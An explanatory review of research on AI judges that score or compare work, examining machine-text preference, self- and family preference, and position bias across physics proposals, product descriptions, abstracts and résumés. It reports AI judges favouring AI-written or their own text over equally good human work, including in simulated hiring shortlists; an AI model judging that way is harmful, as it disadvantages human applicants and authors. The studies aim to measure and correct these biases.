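# Can AI Judges Fairly Compare Human and AI Work?

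## What an AI judge does and what a fair verdict means

An AI judge is a language model that scores a piece of work or chooses the better of two pieces. Developers first used such judges to compare chatbots, because human grading is slow and expensive. Researchers now also use them to rate scientific papers, research ideas and applications for time at large laboratories. In a growing number of these evaluations, a person's work competes with an AI model's. Because the judge is also an AI model, anyone who relies on its verdict needs to know whether it reflects the quality of the work or the kind of author.

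For *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), graduate students and postdocs wrote one-page plans for eight research projects. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek wrote plans for the same projects, given the same title, background and goal. The basic comparison within a project has one human plan, one AI plan and one judge, such as Claude Opus 4.8, that does not see the authors' names. Four physicists, who also graded the plans without names, gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human plans 3.59 and the AI plans 4.47. ChatGPT Pro 5.5, the other main AI judge, gave them 3.47 and 4.41. Either the AI judges detected merit that the physicists missed, or they were biased toward AI work. Eight projects and four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another,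 are too few to settle which.

### Scores, pairwise comparisons and win share

Liu and colleagues used a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. Their judges gave every plan a mark from 1 to 5 for each of clarity, choice of methods, resource planning, and feasibility. For feasibility, a plan with a realistic timeline and a clear treatment of risks earns a 5, and one with no workable timeline earns a 1. The judge's overall mark is the average of the four.

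In a pairwise comparison, the judge instead sees two pieces of work and picks one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the trade-off between the two formats. Absolute scores can miss small differences between two pieces and are likely to drift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is better on both counts, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes a research facility where an AI judge compared every pair of proposals in each application round. The prompt told the judge to summarise both proposals and reason about them before naming a winner. A round of 100 proposals would need 4,950 comparisons. Many researchers accept the extra comparisons because, as *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) notes of earlier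 work, AI judges agree with humans more closely when they compare than when they assign scores.

The usual summary of a pairwise contest is the win share, the fraction of valid comparisons that one side wins. This excludes trials in which the judge returns no usable choice, which for some judges are a sizeable part of the total. Win share also ignores how large each win is. In the physics contest, both AI judges scored the AI plans above the human plan in all eight projects, while the physicists did so in three. If each project counts as one comparison, the AI side's win share is 100% with the AI judges and 37.5% with the human panel, although the panel's average scores for the two sides were almost identical.

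### Three leans and the score equation

An AI judge can favour an AI contestant in three ways, and each calls for its own remedy.

Machine-text preference is a judge's tendency to favour text by any AI model over human text of equal quality. If all AI judges share it, replacing one with another does not help, and the organiser has to remove the cues of machine style or bring in human graders. Family preference is an extra tendency to favour models from the judge's own developer or training lineage. The organiser can avoid it by using a cross-family judge, which comes from a different model family than every AI contestant. Own-model preference, which most papers call self-preference, is a tendency to favour text from the judge's own model more than quality and machine-text preference explain. Using any other model as judge avoids it, though a sibling model may show family preference instead.

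It helps to write the judge's verdict as a sum:

G = Q + M + F + S + e

G is the score the judge gives the AI work minus the score it gives the human work. Q is the true quality gap, which is positive if the AI work is better. M is machine-text preference, which can affect every contest between a human and an AI. F is family preference, which is zero unless a model related to the judge wrote the AI work. S is own-model preference, which is zero unless the judge's own model wrote the AI work. The last term, e, is noise, which covers whatever would change if the same judge graded again or the organiser had drawn other projects.

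A single contest gives one value of G, which isn't enough to work out the separate terms that add up to it. A design with several authors and several judges tells us more about those terms. The table gives G for the physics contest, computed from the average scores that Liu and colleagues report. Each entry is a grader's score for a model's plans minus the same grader's score for the human plans.

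| Author of the AI plans | Human panel | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.27 | +1.04 | +1.19 |
| Claude | 0.00 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek | +0.22 | +0.94 | +0.94 |

The models that wrote the plans were a year older than the judges, so S is zero throughout. Any F would show up as a difference between the two AI judges on the same author's plans. ChatGPT's plans did 0.15 points better with the ChatGPT judge than with the Claude judge, and Claude's plans did 0.03 points worse with the Claude judge. Average scores typically varied by about half a point from project to project, so neither difference means much. Liu and colleagues also report no sign of a same-vendor preference.

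None of the judges was related to DeepSeek, so F and S are both zero for its plans, and the gap of 0.94 consists of Q, M and noise. If the human panel measured quality correctly, Q is 0.22 and machine-text preference (M) is about 0.7 points. If the panel undervalued the AI plans, M is smaller. Adding more AI judges would not show which is true, because a machine-text preference they all share would affect their scores in the same way as a real difference in quality.

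The closest published model to the equation is a regression by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025). *Play Favorites* models each score from an AI judge as the sum of the judge's general leniency, a multiple of an independent quality score, an own-model term, a family term and an error. There is no M because all the contestants are AI models. The multiple is useful because a judge may stretch or squeeze the scale that humans use, and the simple sum above assumes that it does neither. Flaws in the quality score can also distort the regression's results. If the judge prefers long answers, the human graders do not, and the judge's own answers are short, the judge's preference for length can offset a real own-model preference and hide it.

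### Fairness and the yardstick for equal quality

A judge is fair between humans and AI if each side's win share is one half when their work is equally good. In the equation, this means G should average zero whenever Q is zero.

This definition assumes equal quality, so the AI win share alone doesn't show whether a judge is fair. A 70% share can be fair if the AI work is better, while a 50% share can be unfair if the human work is better and the judge's bias toward AI makes up the difference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulated the second case by giving a judge a constant bias toward its own texts and making those texts worse than the competing ones. The average scores of the two groups came out close despite the difference in quality. A coin toss is also fair by this definition, so a useful judge must also favor the better work when quality differs.

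So someone has to establish, without relying on the judge, which pieces are equally good. There are a few possible ways to do this, and each has problems.

A human panel, meaning people who grade the same work without knowing who wrote it, can judge almost any kind of work. Its main weakness is that graders disagree. Even when Zheng and colleagues had people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers, two graders picked the same winner only 81% of the time, excluding ties.

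That problem doesn't arise when there is a known right answer. In mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program can check which contestant is correct. But a research proposal has no answer key, and two correct proofs may still differ in quality.

A later outcome, such as whether a proposed experiment worked, is closest to what a contest organiser wants to know. But it comes late, and only for work that someone carried out. It also depends on the skill and luck of the people who did the work, as well as the quality of the proposal.

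### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick the piece shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same question twice, which gave two very similar answers, and then showed the pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent across the two orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1's in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

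Newer judges still show position bias, and its direction varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict when the order was swapped. It chose whichever item came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot replies, eight AI judges changed their verdicts after a swap in 31% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias is strongest when the two pieces are close in quality, and these are the pairs on which a test of fairness depends.

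Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Judges Matters* that indecision cannot explain every case in which a judge changes its verdict after two pieces swap order. If a judge prefers one piece and reports that preference with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Across their four judge families, 55.4% of pairs changed winner after a swap, and for Gemma 2 the figure was 78.8%. A judge that ignored content and picked the first piece with probability q would name different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches Gemma 2's rate when q is about 0.88.

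The standard remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a piece as the winner only if the judge preferred it both times, and they counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. A judge that chooses purely by position then gives neither side an advantage.

It does, however, push the measured win share toward one half. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, who had AI models choose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products, papers and films, give a worked example. Suppose a judge takes the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining comparisons. Because each pair appears in both orders, the AI text comes first half the time, so position hands it half of the 80%. The measured win share is

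0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58

When this judge responds to content, it chooses the AI text nine times in ten, a much stronger lean than a reader would infer from 58%. The raw rate of first choices can also mislead. It would be 90% in this example, which overstates how often the judge chooses by position, because half of the content-based choices also happen to land on the first item.

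The distortion is large in practice. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 27 runs from the Laurito data that recorded which position the judge chose. Position decided 40% of the items in the median run and 84% in the worst. Leaving those items out changed the AI side's win share by 14.5 percentage points on average. An organiser should therefore publish the reversal rate beside the win share, and preferably also the win share among pairs with the same verdict in both orders. That last figure is a check on the headline result and cannot replace it, because pairs with consistent verdicts are not a random sample. When Awuni and colleagues restricted their data to such pairs, their estimate of family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points, but they decline to treat the higher number as a correction.

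Order swapping can also reduce accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found drops of 6.5 to 11.1 points for three judge models on a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Switching to rubric scoring doesn't entirely avoid order effects, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order of the criteria in a rubric affects the scores. Even with the least biased judge in that study, correcting for order changed the top-ranked answer in 21 to 38% of cases.

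### Early findings and their revision

In a 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues introduced the idea that AI judges favour their own answers, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. They compared the win shares that AI judges and human graders gave six models on 80 questions. GPT-4 gave itself a win share 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited to show whether the bias existed.

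Later studies used better controls and found a less consistent effect. Using human ratings to measure quality, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found own-model preference in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost none in older Claude models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour their own wrong answers more than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined stayed statistically significant under that comparison. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that own-model preference disappeared in blind judging of material without stylistic cues, but that labelling an entry as the judge's own raised its score.

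There is some evidence of family preference. Awuni and colleagues found it in all four model families they tested, at 3.4 to 8.4 points. The largest effects so far are for machine-text preference. In the Laurito data, Żatuchin estimates own-model preference at 1.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the same AI judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

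## Testing whether a judge prefers machine-written text

A test for machine-text preference uses two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by an AI model. The AI judge chooses between them in both orders without being told who wrote which, and a human panel then makes the same choice. Suppose the judge chooses the AI text 80% of the time. If people choose it 78% of the time, the AI text is probably just better. If people choose it 40% of the time, quality as people see it can't explain the judge's choices, and the 40-point difference is an estimate of the judge's bias toward AI text.

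In the score equation, the panel's share is used as an estimate of the quality gap Q, and subtracting it leaves the judge's leanings. This method counts merit that the judge detects and people miss as bias, and it misses any weakness for AI prose that people share with the judge, which Laurito and colleagues call "AI charisma". A difference of zero therefore means only that the judge's taste matches the panel's.

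### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito and colleagues ran the test for a 2025 paper in PNAS. They used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models wrote the AI versions and then served as judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

The AI writers needed the facts of each item without the human prose. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and the writers worked from that list and the product's title. For abstracts, they received the full paper with the abstract removed and a word limit, because without a limit their abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones. For films, they received only the title and year, so they had to recall the plot from training. The film comparison is the least controlled, since the two summaries could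 differ in content as well as style.

The judge had to recommend a product, choose a paper for a literature review, or recommend a film to buy, each time from two options. Its instructions didn't mention the writing. The two descriptions in each pair were of the same item, so a judge that kept choosing the AI version was treating prose style as evidence about the item.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same comparisons for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They didn't know who had written what, and they could say they had no preference. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text.

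| Item and AI writer | People | AI judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product result is the clearest because people and AI judges had opposite preferences. Żatuchin recounted the stored results and found that each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so no single unusual judge explains the result. Żatuchin also found no detectable preference among the judges for text from their own model, so nearly all of the gap comes from a preference for machine-written text.

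The judge's lean toward machine-written text also depends heavily on the writer and the type of text. It shrinks from 53 points to 37 when GPT-3.5 writes the product descriptions, and it disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. An organiser therefore has to test the judge on the kind of work entered in the contest, because a figure from product descriptions can't be used to correct the scores of research proposals.

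### How much the human panel can bear

The estimate of bias depends on the accuracy of the human shares in the table, which Laurito and colleagues describe as preliminary. In an early version from 2024, which had no films, they listed between 214 and 322 human choices for each writer's products or abstracts. If every choice were independent, 240 choices would make the panel's share accurate to within about six percentage points. But a few people made all the choices, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

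Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each rater makes m choices, and any two choices by the same rater have correlation ρ, then n choices carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take six raters with 40 choices each and a modest correlation of 0.05, a value chosen for illustration. Their 240 choices are worth about 81 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 11 points. That hardly matters for a gap of 53 points, but it is as large as the gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts. With 40 raters making six choices each, the same 240 choices would be worth 192, for a margin of about seven points. An organiser with a fixed budget for human grading should therefore recruit more people and ask less of each.

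Ties are another source of doubt. The 2024 version counted people's "no preference" answers in the total, which lowered the percentage who chose the AI text, but excluded the AI judges' unclear answers. Excluding people's ties too would raise their preference for GPT-3.5's abstracts in that version from 46% to 53%. If the published figures follow the same rule and have a similar number of ties, the 11-point gap would shrink by more than half, while the product gaps would barely change.

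Invalid answers from the AI judges are also a problem, mainly with films. According to Żatuchin, GPT-3.5 gave no valid choice in 108 to 142 of the 500 film trials for each writer. In three stored runs where it judged GPT-4's film summaries, it gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers, and the AI text's share rose from 54% to 66% to 70%. The last of these is the published run. A film result can therefore move by more than the 12-point gap between people and AI judges just because the judge answers less often, although averaging over five judges reduces this effect.

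The results for abstracts are harder to interpret because people also leaned toward GPT-4's versions. The AI judges chose them 78% of the time, and people chose them 61% of the time. In 2024 Laurito and colleagues considered the bias clear for products but called the abstract results inconclusive, since AI models might write better abstracts than scientists do. In the published paper, they report similar figures for abstracts and count the difference between the AI judges' share and people's as evidence of bias.

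In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that an AI model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the AI versions, most strongly for clarity and excitement, but chose the human original in a substantial portion of cases. They split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the AI text. The same AI judge can therefore look less biased beside a human panel that grades clarity than beside one that grades trustworthiness, because the panel grading clarity will prefer the AI text more often.

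### The letter to PNAS and the reply

In a letter the journal printed in September 2025, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the study's design assumes the human and AI texts are equal in substance. Human writing, especially by amateurs, may seem less polished, in which case part of the apparent bias would reflect a real difference in quality. Yu suggested adding expert-written texts or controlling for the quality of the prose.

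In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts typically wrote the product descriptions and abstracts, since sellers often hire professionals and researchers labour over their abstracts. They added that they had included the human panel to address this objection. This second point is convincing for products, because the panel would not have preferred the sellers' texts if they had been noticeably clumsier. It is less convincing for abstracts, where the panel did see some advantage in the AI text.

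A human panel can't rule out that AI judges see something people miss. The 2024 paper raised the possibility that AI models are "superhuman" shoppers. That is hard to believe in the product test, because both descriptions are of the same product and even a perfect shopper couldn't find a better one. This argument doesn't apply to comparisons of papers or proposals, where the text is all or much of the work and a reader may reasonably count clear writing in its favour. The product experiment therefore shows that AI judges can be swayed by style when style is irrelevant, but not how much of their preference for an AI-written proposal is a mistake.

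Yu also questioned whether the judges were responding to AI authorship. None of the texts carried a label, so the judges may only have been reacting to surface habits of style common in current models' writing. Kulveit and colleagues accepted that this was possible but thought it would still be a fault, because the judge would be treating style as evidence that the product is better, and human sellers would lose out in the same way. The distinction does affect the remedy, because a judge that responds to style will go on favouring AI text after an organiser removes the names.

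Ordinary social bias may also explain part of the result. Human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and AI prose mostly lacks them. Laurito and colleagues note that a judge could prefer AI text partly because it rates text with those signs lower, and that their data can't separate this from a preference for AI prose itself. If social bias is part of the cause, the preference for AI text would do the most harm to people who already face discrimination.

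The last disagreement was over what good writing is for. Yu suggested that AI models' preferences might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice, because the models learn to imitate effective communication. If so, it is unclear whether to correct the judge or to give more people access to AI writing tools. Kulveit and colleagues replied that "effective" has no meaning without a specified audience. If the audience is human, they argued, the human panel is the right standard, and the AI judges departed from it. Both sides agreed that the question needs larger and more varied human panels.

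### Résumés

Job applicants now use AI models to write résumés, and employers use AI models to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied how these uses interact, starting with 2,245 human-written résumés from 24 occupations, all dating from before AI writing tools became common. They removed each résumé's summary and had nine models each write a new one, 30 to 80 words long, from the remaining text. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, shown in random order. The prompt asked which candidate's résumé was stronger, but the model saw only the two summaries.

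Xu and colleagues report the probability that the judge selects the AI summary minus the probability that it selects the human one. A difference of 82% means that the AI summary wins 91 comparisons in 100 and the human summary wins 9. Before adjustment for quality, the difference was between 26% and 98% for eight of the nine models.

They tried to hold quality constant in several ways. Both summaries described the same person, and the word limit kept the AI versions from winning by sheer length. A regression then adjusted for measurable features of the text, including word count, long words, tone, pronouns and overlap with the rest of the résumé. It estimates a coefficient β for the judge's own summaries, and the adjusted difference in selection probabilities is

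e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, which gives 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, or 82%. Six of the nine models were between 67% and 82%, the range the paper highlights. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, were at 28% and 12%. The smallest, LLaMA-3.2-1B, showed no preference.

The adjusted figures measure bias imperfectly. Some of the features, such as tone and the use of pronouns, are marks of machine style, so adjusting for them can remove part of the bias. The features also do not capture some merits, such as a good choice of what to emphasise, so the effect of those merits stays in the estimate. The regression also had little variation in GPT-4o's choices to draw on, since an unadjusted difference of 98% means that it chose the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs.

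Xu and colleagues hired 18 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B all kept choosing their own summaries even where the annotators thought the human one was better. But the annotators could open the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the judges saw only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate. A summary that lists a degree, a second language and a customer satisfaction rating may make the candidate look stronger without being the better summary.

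In another experiment, Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording. Each model polished the human summary under instructions to keep every qualification and add none. GPT-4o's adjusted difference fell from 82% to 49% and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 78% to 47%, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell only from 79% to 69%. The extra facts in the original AI summaries therefore probably explain some of the original difference, but a large preference remains without them. Some of that preference may be deserved, since polishing is supposed to improve a text. LLaMA-3.2-1B instead preferred the human originals, by a statistically significant 6%.

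A judge that prefers its own text to a human's may favor its own model's writing, machine-written text in general, or both, though the paper calls the effect self-preference. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3.3 70B consistently preferred its own summaries to those of other models, so for these two judges, a general preference for machine-written text is more likely to explain most of the effect.

### The simulated shortlist

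Xu and colleagues then simulated a shortlist to estimate how the preference would affect applicants' chances. In each run they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each of them twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the judge's own model. The judge picked four of the ten entries for interview. A judge with no preference would pick two of each kind on average. Over 30 runs in each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human ones. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in automotive work and agriculture.

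The phrase "more likely" may understate the result. The underlying chart plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If those are shares of the shortlist, a value of 60 means that AI versions filled 80% of the places and human versions 20%, so AI versions were four times as likely to succeed. A value of 23 means shares of about 62% and 38%.

Several assumptions push the simulated advantage above what a real applicant could expect. The judge sees only the summary, the one part that the AI model rewrote, whereas an employer would also see the work history and qualifications. The judge also decides without a recruiter. Half of the entries come from the judge's own model, and none come from applicants who used a different one. The advantage would also disappear if every applicant used the same model. The simulation is less useful for estimating the odds in a real job market than for showing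 that a preference in pairwise comparisons persists when the judge picks from a larger pool.

### Evidence from 2026

The judges in both studies are now old, and the results for newer judges come from studies with different designs. The physics contest is the closest to the original test. Its AI judges favoured the AI plans, while the human panel did not. The contest was small, but it gives no sign that recent models have lost this preference.

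Fiction shows a similar split. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and an AI judge score stories on 11 dimensions of creativity without being told the source. The AI judge strongly favoured the AI-written stories, and its scores agreed poorly with those people gave. On some dimensions it gave every AI story the same score, whichever model had written it, while its scores for human stories were lower and more varied. Such a judge is unfair to human writers and no use for ranking AI stories.

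AI judges' preference for machine-written text seems to depend on how different the two texts are. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), AI judges preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, including summaries written by other models, and the preference was stronger when the two summaries had less wording in common. When the summaries were more alike, position bias had more influence. This pattern is consistent with judges responding to style, but summaries that differ in wording can also differ in content. Only human choices on the same pairs could show whether the judges were favoring a style or choosing the better summary.

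Comparing AI judges with people can also test for a preference for a single feature of style. *Judging the Judges* did this for markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, two annotators favoured the markdown version 57% of the time, and four of five AI judges favoured it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Two annotators are too few for a precise figure, but an organiser can easily act on the result by putting all entries into the same format before judging.

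Author labels can distort the test if the judge sees them, because a preference for a label can add to a preference for the prose or hide it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) varied the author label on a text and found that the effect differed between documents. Claude scored a text on chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival, while Gemini scored another text 0.28 lower under a rival's label. The pattern was similar for human-written and AI-written texts, so the judges were reacting to the combination of label and document. The test therefore has to keep authorship out of the prompt, including the file names.

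## Separating favouritism toward a judge's own model from deserved wins

An AI judge that picks its own model's answers over a rival's 70% of the time may be showing favouritism, or those answers may be better. Organisers usually choose strong models as judges, and strong models tend to write better answers. In the score equation, own-model preference (S) and the quality gap (Q) both raise the judge's score for its own model, so the two can't be separated using the win share alone. If the rival is a person, machine-text preference (M) also affects the result, so most studies of own-model preference compare AI models with one another.

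### Whether judges recognise their own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether AI judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles, each of which already had a human summary. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In one test it picked the summary it thought was better, and in another the one it thought it had written. GPT-4 identified its own work with 73.5% accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human, but a general preference for machine-written text could equally explain this.

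The study had no human grades but still found a sign of bias. Two models judged the same pairs of summaries, one written by each model, and their average preferences for their own work added up to more than one. So on some articles each model must have preferred its own summary, though only one summary can be better. But two honest judges with different tastes would produce the same result if each also wrote to its own taste.

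To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own work, using summaries of 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and across the trained models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same linear relationship. Judges slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before training, so the training had not simply improved their writing.

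This is suggestive, but the training also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices generally. A model that has learned a cue for answering "which one is mine?" may also use it to answer "which one is better?", since the two prompts are very similar. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully establish causation and that they did not control for quality.

Later studies cast doubt on whether models can recognise their own output. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), a model writes a security question whose answer should reveal whether it or another model is replying. Several models answer without knowing the purpose, and the first model tries to pick out its own answer. *Know Thyself?* (2025) also studied self-recognition. According to Żatuchin's literature review, neither study found consistent self-recognition across ten models.

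A judge can prefer its own text without recognising it. Żatuchin cites a 2024 paper by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, whoever had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this tendency would raise the score it gives itself. It is still unclear whether predictability or recognition better explains self-preference, because a 2026 study of rubric scoring, discussed below, found a closer link with recognition. An organiser can't rule out own-model preference by showing that a judge fails to identify its own work.

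### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions allow a direct test, because a program can establish who deserved to win. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They analysed the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and separated justified from harmful preference with two measures:

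justified share = correct votes for own answer / all votes for own answer

harmful rate = votes for own wrong answer / pairs where own answer is wrong and the rival's is right

Most of the strongest judges' votes for their own answers were deserved, but these judges also usually chose their own answer when only the rival's was right. On 500 mathematics problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for its own answers were correct. But when its answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that rate was 73%.

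Both figures can be true at once. Suppose a judge votes on 1,000 pairs, each with one right answer. Its own answer is right in 960 pairs, and it votes for that answer every time. In the other 40 pairs, it votes for its own wrong answer 34 times, or 85%, which is close to the measured rate. It has then voted for itself 994 times and been correct in 960 of those votes, or 96.6%.

The harmful rate matters more in a close contest. If the judge's model and its rival were each right in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, a judge that behaved the same way would give its own model 925 wins. A judge that looks almost perfectly fair when its model faces weak opponents can therefore be useless when the opponent is equally good.

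Chen and colleagues also found that models that got more answers right were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three kinds of task, which is a reason to choose a judge that is good at the task itself. Letting the judge reason before its verdict also lowered the harmful rate, especially with models trained to reason at length, though later studies found that this worked less reliably.

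Favouritism probably explains only part of the 86%. A model that misunderstood a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and may then accept a wrong answer from anyone.

### Other models' wrong answers as a baseline

Roytburg and colleagues designed their comparison to remove this kind of error. They took questions that the judge's model had answered wrongly and a reference model had answered correctly, and looked for other models that had also failed. The judge compared its own wrong answer with the reference, and then compared another model's wrong answer with the same reference. For each question, the estimate of own-model preference is

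Δ = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

If the judge simply lacks the ability to evaluate the answers, both probabilities will be high and Δ will be near zero. For open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answers, other AI models decided which answer had lost.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier experimental designs, with a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The table shows some of the results. Its starting figures differ from Chen and colleagues' because they are average probabilities rather than counts of verdicts.

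| Judge and task | Items | Probability of voting for own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 20 | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 144 | 31% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 59 | 49% | −18 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 104 | 47% | −23 points |

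The last two rows come from the same summarisation task that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each voted for other models' losing summaries more often than for their own losing summaries, so the original evidence of self-preference in these two judges disappears under this control. The negative figures do not establish a bias against their own summaries either, because GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and the other models' losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

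Among the larger models, however, several strong Qwen and Llama judges kept an excess of 10 to 23 points, and on MMLU the excess was significant for seven of 11 judges. This is possibly because a judge accepts its own wrong answer when it would still give that answer, but rejects a different wrong answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake, and the results were consistent, though less precise.

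A judge gives its own model an unearned advantage whether it repeats its own misunderstandings or favours its own style, so the cause of the excess hardly matters to a contest organiser except when choosing a remedy. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason first, which should help with misunderstandings, worked inconsistently once they applied their baseline. Qwen judges often showed more self-preference after reasoning.

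### Pairs matched for quality

Most contests between human and AI work have no answer key. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pairs of answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. As a check, three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs in a sample weighted toward difficult cases.

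Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when comparing two other models' equally good answers. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, the difference was 74.1% − 43.4%, or about 31 points in its own favour. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 19.3% − 42.2%, or about 23 points against itself. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant lean.

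When one answer was clearly better, seven of the 20 judges picked it less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to guessing. Of the 13 competent judges, six favoured their own model by more than eight points, four were biased against it by more than eight points, and three fell between. A competent judge can therefore still be biased, either for or against its own model.

The subtraction corrects for position bias better than it corrects for preferences for style. When a judge compares two other models' answers, the choice of which one to designate is arbitrary, so the expected baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, and whose own answers are always the longest, would choose its own answer every time. Against a baseline of 50%, it would score 50 points for self-preference, even though it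 would favour any other model's long answers just as strongly. The subtraction would not remove this preference for style, although Yang and colleagues present it as removing such preferences.

The same problem affects the negative scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have rejected its own answers because it judges quality differently from GPT-5 and Gemini, which had decided which answers counted as equal. The results are good evidence that a judge's own answers can fare much better or worse than neutral AI graders' ratings would predict, but weaker evidence that authorship is the reason.

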